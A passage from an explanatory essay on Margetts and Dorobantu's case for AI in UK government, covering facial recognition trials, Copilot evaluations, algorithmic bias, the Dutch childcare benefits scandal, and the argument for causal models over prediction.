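Results also vary by location. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports on a six-month pilot in Croydon, where police mounted cameras on lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people walked past, and officers made 173 arrests. The force plans to bring fixed cameras to the West End by the end of 2026. A trial by the railway police in London did poorly by comparison. It cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but Liang's *London expands LFR despite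 weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology.

In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police announced that a court had found its policy compatible with human rights law. Campaigners still want the police to stop using the technology until Parliament passes specific rules. On 4 November, the Home Office promised such rules and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would contain the rules, for England and Wales. They were still a proposal in mid-November, so for now the police rely on existing law and their own policies.

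### Language models and routine transactions

In 2019, Margetts and Dorobantu proposed that agencies personalise services with software that would use records of past pupils or patients to learn what would suit the next one. They did not foresee chatbots, which can tailor an answer to whatever a person types without using such records. But the main government trials of language models have measured how much time officials save, so they provide little evidence of whether the public gets a more personal service.

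The Department for Business and Trade tried Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024. In its evaluation, published in 2025, the department asked staff how much time they had saved and compared how people performed set tasks with and without the software. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though they saved very little time on emails. They were slower at analysing data in Excel, and their analysis was worse. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive, although measuring productivity was not a main aim of the trial. The National Audit Office similarly concluded in 2026 that large savings had yet to appear.

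Much larger gains might come from automating the transactions themselves, such as applications for a licence or a benefit. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), Straub, Hashem and colleagues, including Margetts, estimated that UK central government handles about a billion transactions with the public each year, across some 400 services. They classed 143 million of these as complex but repetitive, and judged 84% of those, or about 120 million a year, to be highly automatable with AI.

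The figure is thus about an eighth of all transactions, and it describes what might be possible. Straub, Hashem and colleagues calculate that if AI saved one minute on each of the 143 million complex transactions, it would free about 1,200 person-years of work a year. The one-minute saving is an assumption, so a department would have to measure the real saving for each service and subtract the time staff spend checking the software's decisions and correcting its mistakes.

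## How have critics and the authors answered the argument?

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the comment. Trade journalists covered it, and scholars cite it, often in a single sentence. Straub and colleagues cite it when they predict that AI in government will bring more demand for personalised services and more use of forecasting. Margetts cites it when she writes that governments lag behind companies, and Margetts and Dunleavy list it among the references in their 2024 history. All three works share an author with the comment, and none of them tests its argument when citing it.

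The serious objections come from critics of government AI in general, who were not responding to Margetts and Dorobantu. Many of these objections apply to the claim that AI could make government less biased.

### Could AI make government fairer?

Margetts and Dorobantu accepted that machine learning can pick up prejudice from the records it learns from. They replied that these biases had "existed for centuries in governance systems", and that exposing them could be a step towards overcoming them. Flood reports that they compared government use of AI to driverless cars, which people expect to be safer than human drivers. They suggested that society might likewise tolerate less bias from a government that uses AI than from human officials.

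The comparison overlooks that a wrongly refused benefit claim, unlike a car crash, looks just like a correct refusal until someone investigates. AI will make government fairer only if someone measures the bias and has the power to correct it, and the correction works.

Margetts overstated the change when she told Trendall that bias was becoming explicit for the first time because the data now existed, and that nobody could previously have said whether courts sentenced people more harshly because of their race. In *Race and Sentencing* (1992), the criminologist Roger Hood compared sentences in English Crown Courts and found that judges were more likely to imprison black defendants than white defendants in similar cases. But digital records make such studies much cheaper, and an agency can repeat them every month.

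A study like Hood's needs records and statistics, not AI. A justice ministry can look for racial gaps in sentencing without giving judges any software, so this part of the argument supports checking human decisions more than automating them. But an auditor can test software in a way nobody can test an official, by running the same case through it twice, altering only the applicant's nationality, and seeing whether the score changes.

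Even with good data, people may disagree about what counts as bias. Margetts discusses COMPAS, software that gives American judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled a much larger share of black defendants than white defendants as higher risk. The software's developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

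Both statements can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with a "high risk" label reoffend, and 20% of those with a "low risk" label do. The software labels 50 people high risk in the first group and 20 in the second. In the first group, 60 people do not reoffend, and 20 of them (one in three) had the high-risk label. In the second, 72 people do not reoffend, and eight of them (one in nine) had the label. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, nobody can close that gap and also keep the labels meaning the same thing for both, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

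The records may also be misleading. Eleonora Harwich, then research director at the think tank Reform, told Trendall that the way people collect data is "a social construct". She said, for example, that a model trained on one hospital trust's unrepresentative patients will not work at other trusts.

### Who can correct the bias?

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of the argument because the bias was easy to find, yet it harmed people for years. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to flag benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. Applications with the highest scores went to an official, who received no explanation of the score. The authority made many parents repay their entire benefit, sometimes tens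 of thousands of euros, over small mistakes or unfounded suspicions of fraud. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Part of this story supports Margetts and Dorobantu's argument. Nationality was an explicit input to the model, so the Dutch data protection regulator could establish in 2020 that the authority had used it in a discriminatory way. An official's private prejudice would have been harder to prove. But the authority did not act promptly on evidence of wrongdoing. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

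A better model would not have prevented the whole scandal. Officials also investigated families without relying on the model, and they enforced the repayment rules with extreme severity. If the authority had removed nationality from the model and changed nothing else, it would have spread the same harsh treatment more evenly. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, similarly blames the harm from government AI on both biased data and "exclusionary social policy agendas". It also criticises the hope that AI can get around political questions by making "objective" decisions.

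Government agencies also have little power to correct bias when a supplier owns the software. Margetts cites the US border agency, which could not explain the failure rates of its biometric scanners because the technology was proprietary. She told Pearson that AI tends to spread responsibility across many parties. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, the fault might lie with the company that built the chatbot, the one that offers it to the public, or the one that developed the underlying language model.

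Britain recently added a source of outside criticism, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel. It first met in March 2026 and again in June, according to the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). The panel is meant to draw on frontline workers, academics, companies and civil society groups. Its job is to challenge and advise the government and help shape standards, so a department that disagrees with it can presumably go ahead anyway.

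### Can the correction work?

Sometimes the only way to correct a system is to switch it off. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The reasons included agencies' doubts that the systems worked, legal challenges, and criticism from journalists and campaigners. Redden and colleagues looked only for cancelled systems, so we cannot tell from their study what proportion of government AI fails. The study shows that bias is one problem among several, and that the pressure to stop often comes from outside the agency.

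*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, goes further and questions all "predictive optimization", their term for software that predicts what will happen to individuals so that decisions about them can be based on the predictions. Developers usually justify such software by its accuracy. Wang and colleagues list seven flaws that undermine this justification and look for them in eight real systems, including the child-risk tool used in Allegheny County. Many outcomes in people's lives are hard to predict, and the data often measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes. Unequal performance between groups is hard to fix by adjusting the model, and people struggle to contest a score.

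Wang and colleagues argue that developers should have to answer these objections before anyone relies on their software. That seems right for decisions that can badly harm someone, but many of the same objections apply to human officials, who also guess about people's futures and can be hard to challenge. Margetts and Dorobantu compared AI with those officials rather than with a perfect system, and the narrower racial gap in Allegheny's investigations suggests that software can sometimes help. The agency needs to compare outcomes with and without the software, because neither its accuracy nor a list of its flaws is enough to decide whether to use it.

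In 2021, Dorobantu and Margetts wrote that critics had "rightly" attacked machine learning in criminal justice and child protection for invading privacy and discriminating unlawfully. They concluded that developers must make ethics "part of the science", not that governments should give up on AI. They argued that AI could then help to uncover human biases, and that reducing those biases might become its most important contribution to the public good.

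Margetts and Dorobantu had already done practical work on AI ethics and explainability. The Turing wrote the section on ethics and safety in the government's guide to using AI, published two months after the comment. The programme also ran citizens' juries on what explanation people would want when AI informed a decision about them. Margetts later noted that public bodies were more willing than companies to choose a less innovative model if it was easier to explain.

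This is a good answer to careless design, but a weaker one to a harsh policy or a manager who ignores warnings. An ethical review at the Dutch tax authority, for example, might well have caught the careless use of nationality. Guidance must also reach the people who use the software. In 2024, Margetts and Dorobantu reported that only 32% of public sector professionals surveyed thought there was clear guidance on using generative AI.

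### Prediction and cause

Margetts and Dorobantu made their most important change to the argument in August 2022. In *Resilient government requires data science reform*, a comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they and Ben MacArthur, a mathematician at the University of Southampton, wrote that understanding causes is arguably more important to policymakers than prediction. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals.

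Suppose a council wants fewer pupils to drop out of school. Its records show that pupils who have changed schools twice are more likely to drop out. This association helps the council predict who will drop out, but does not explain why.

The council then considers an intervention, paying bus fares so that children whose families move house can stay at their old school, and needs to know whether fewer pupils would drop out as a result. The fares should help if changing schools disrupts children's education, but they may do very little if evictions and family breakdown cause both the moves and the dropping out. The same records could fit either explanation. To find out, the council could offer fares to randomly chosen families and compare the results, or build a model with explicit assumptions about cause and effect.

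A counterfactual concerns something that did not happen. One girl's family received the fares and she finished school. Nobody can observe whether she would have finished without them, so the council has to infer it from what it knows about causes.

Margetts and Dorobantu suggested in 2019 that predictions such as risk scores would let authorities target scarce resources. But targeting requires knowing whom the resources will help, which even an accurate risk score doesn't show. Suppose a council has 100 mentors and a model that correctly sorts pupils by their risk of dropping out. One group of 100 pupils has an 80% chance of dropping out, which a mentor would lower to 78%. Another group of 100 has a 40% chance, which a mentor would lower to 20%. If the council follows the risk scores, it gives the mentors to the first group and prevents about two pupils from dropping out, when it could have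 prevented about 20 by giving them to the second.

MacArthur and colleagues concluded that models that find only associations can help officials understand patterns in administrative records, but that governments should not use them to determine policy or to "inform sensitive or high-stakes decisions". In their view, adding an explanation afterwards does not make such a model acceptable. They preferred causal models to black boxes, "no matter how accurate".

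Taken literally, this rules out the 2019 comment's most controversial proposal, a model that uses children's past dealings with public agencies to flag those at risk. Such a model finds associations, and a decision to investigate a family is both sensitive and high-stakes. MacArthur and colleagues do not cite the comment or say that they are revising it, but a conventional child-risk score seems unlikely to satisfy their rule.

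The rule also affects personalised services, if less obviously. A doctor tailoring treatment needs to know how this patient would do on each drug, which is a question about interventions. If a model is trained only on which patients recovered in the past, its predictions may mix a drug's effect with the reasons doctors prescribed it. Personalised medicine and teaching therefore need more than the pattern-finding Netflix uses to recommend films.

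Other proposals withstand this criticism. A restaurant inspector can use an association to decide where to go first, because the visit will show whether the kitchen is dirty, and an unnecessary visit does limited harm. Forecasts of demand for school places can also be useful, as long as nobody treats them as evidence of what a new policy would do. The criticism also strengthens the case for simulations, which are meant to represent how a policy produces its effects, though they are only as reliable as their assumptions.

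The rule is probably too strict as it stands. When a council decides whether to evacuate a street before a flood, the stakes are high, but an accurate forecast based only on past patterns could be good enough. Evacuating the street will not change the height of the river, and everyone already knows why it helps to leave. Causal knowledge matters most when officials do not know what their own action will do, as is often the case when they intervene in a family.

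In 2019, Margetts and Dorobantu had stressed the value of the records that governments were ignoring, but in their 2022 comment MacArthur and colleagues warned against the "allure of 'big data'" and said that governments often have limited access to data. They recommended getting more from sparse data, involving citizens in how agencies collect data, and combining several models with different assumptions, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did when it forecast Covid-19 cases.

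Margetts and Dorobantu kept recommending prediction, but their examples changed. In 2019 they wrote about children who might drop out of school or come to harm. Their examples of individual predictions in 2021 were restaurants and water pipes, and in 2024 they wrote about predicting extreme weather and financial crises. The change fits the argument they made with MacArthur, though they never said they were moving away from scoring people, and the different audiences may partly explain it.

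### From bias to inequality

By 2024 Margetts and colleagues were also worried about who would gain from AI. They cited research that attributed 50–70% of the rise in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016 to technology replacing workers without enough training to offset it, and they expected AI to reinforce the trend. They also pointed out that during the pandemic over a million British children and their families lacked an adequate device or internet connection at home, and even an unbiased online service would fail those families.

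They proposed a "pro-human" approach, a term they took from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Under this approach, AI would take over tedious tasks and help staff provide better services instead of replacing them. They wanted government to treat digital access as a "critical public service", with a dedicated unit responsible for it, and cited an estimate that investing £1.4 billion in digital skills and inclusion could bring benefits of £13.7 billion. They also suggested using language models to collect and analyse complaints, such as those about getting a doctor's appointment.

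This approach partly conflicts with their hopes for productivity. In the same article, they said that AI could automate many routine transactions, but they opposed automating entire decisions. An agency could reconcile the two by using software to gather documents and check forms while an official makes the decision, but this would save less than full automation would. The official would also need enough time and information to disagree with the software, which the Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications did not have.

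In her September 2025 interview with Pearson, Margetts said that AI was more likely to remove parts of people's jobs than whole jobs, though lower-income workers were less likely to get training for new tasks. She said language models had added another source of inequality, because some people can afford the best versions and others cannot. She also called data-driven systems "very opaque" and compared them to a black box, whereas in 2019 she and Dorobantu had hoped that a data-driven government might be more transparent than human officials. The two views are compatible if AI helps researchers see patterns across thousands of decisions while making each decision harder to explain, but that would not help someone who wants to know why an agency refused their claim.

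Both authors have since turned to the wider effects of AI on society. In September 2025, the London School of Economics announced Dorobantu's appointment, and she said she wanted to put people and the social sciences "at the heart of technological progress" (LSE, 2025). Later that month, Dorobantu and Margetts (2025) argued in *Why AI needs social science* that social scientists as well as computer scientists should shape AI, and that AI could in turn transform social science.

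LSE (2026) announced in February that Margetts and Dorobantu would lead an annual Global Forum on AI and the Social Sciences, with a $2 million grant from the MacArthur Foundation. The first forum, planned for September 2026, would cover how AI is changing work and how governments, firms and workers can prepare. Margetts said that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of its social and economic consequences, and that she wanted the forum to inform labour market policy and lead to commitments that support workers. In June, LSE appointed her to lead its new Global Institute for Technology and Society.
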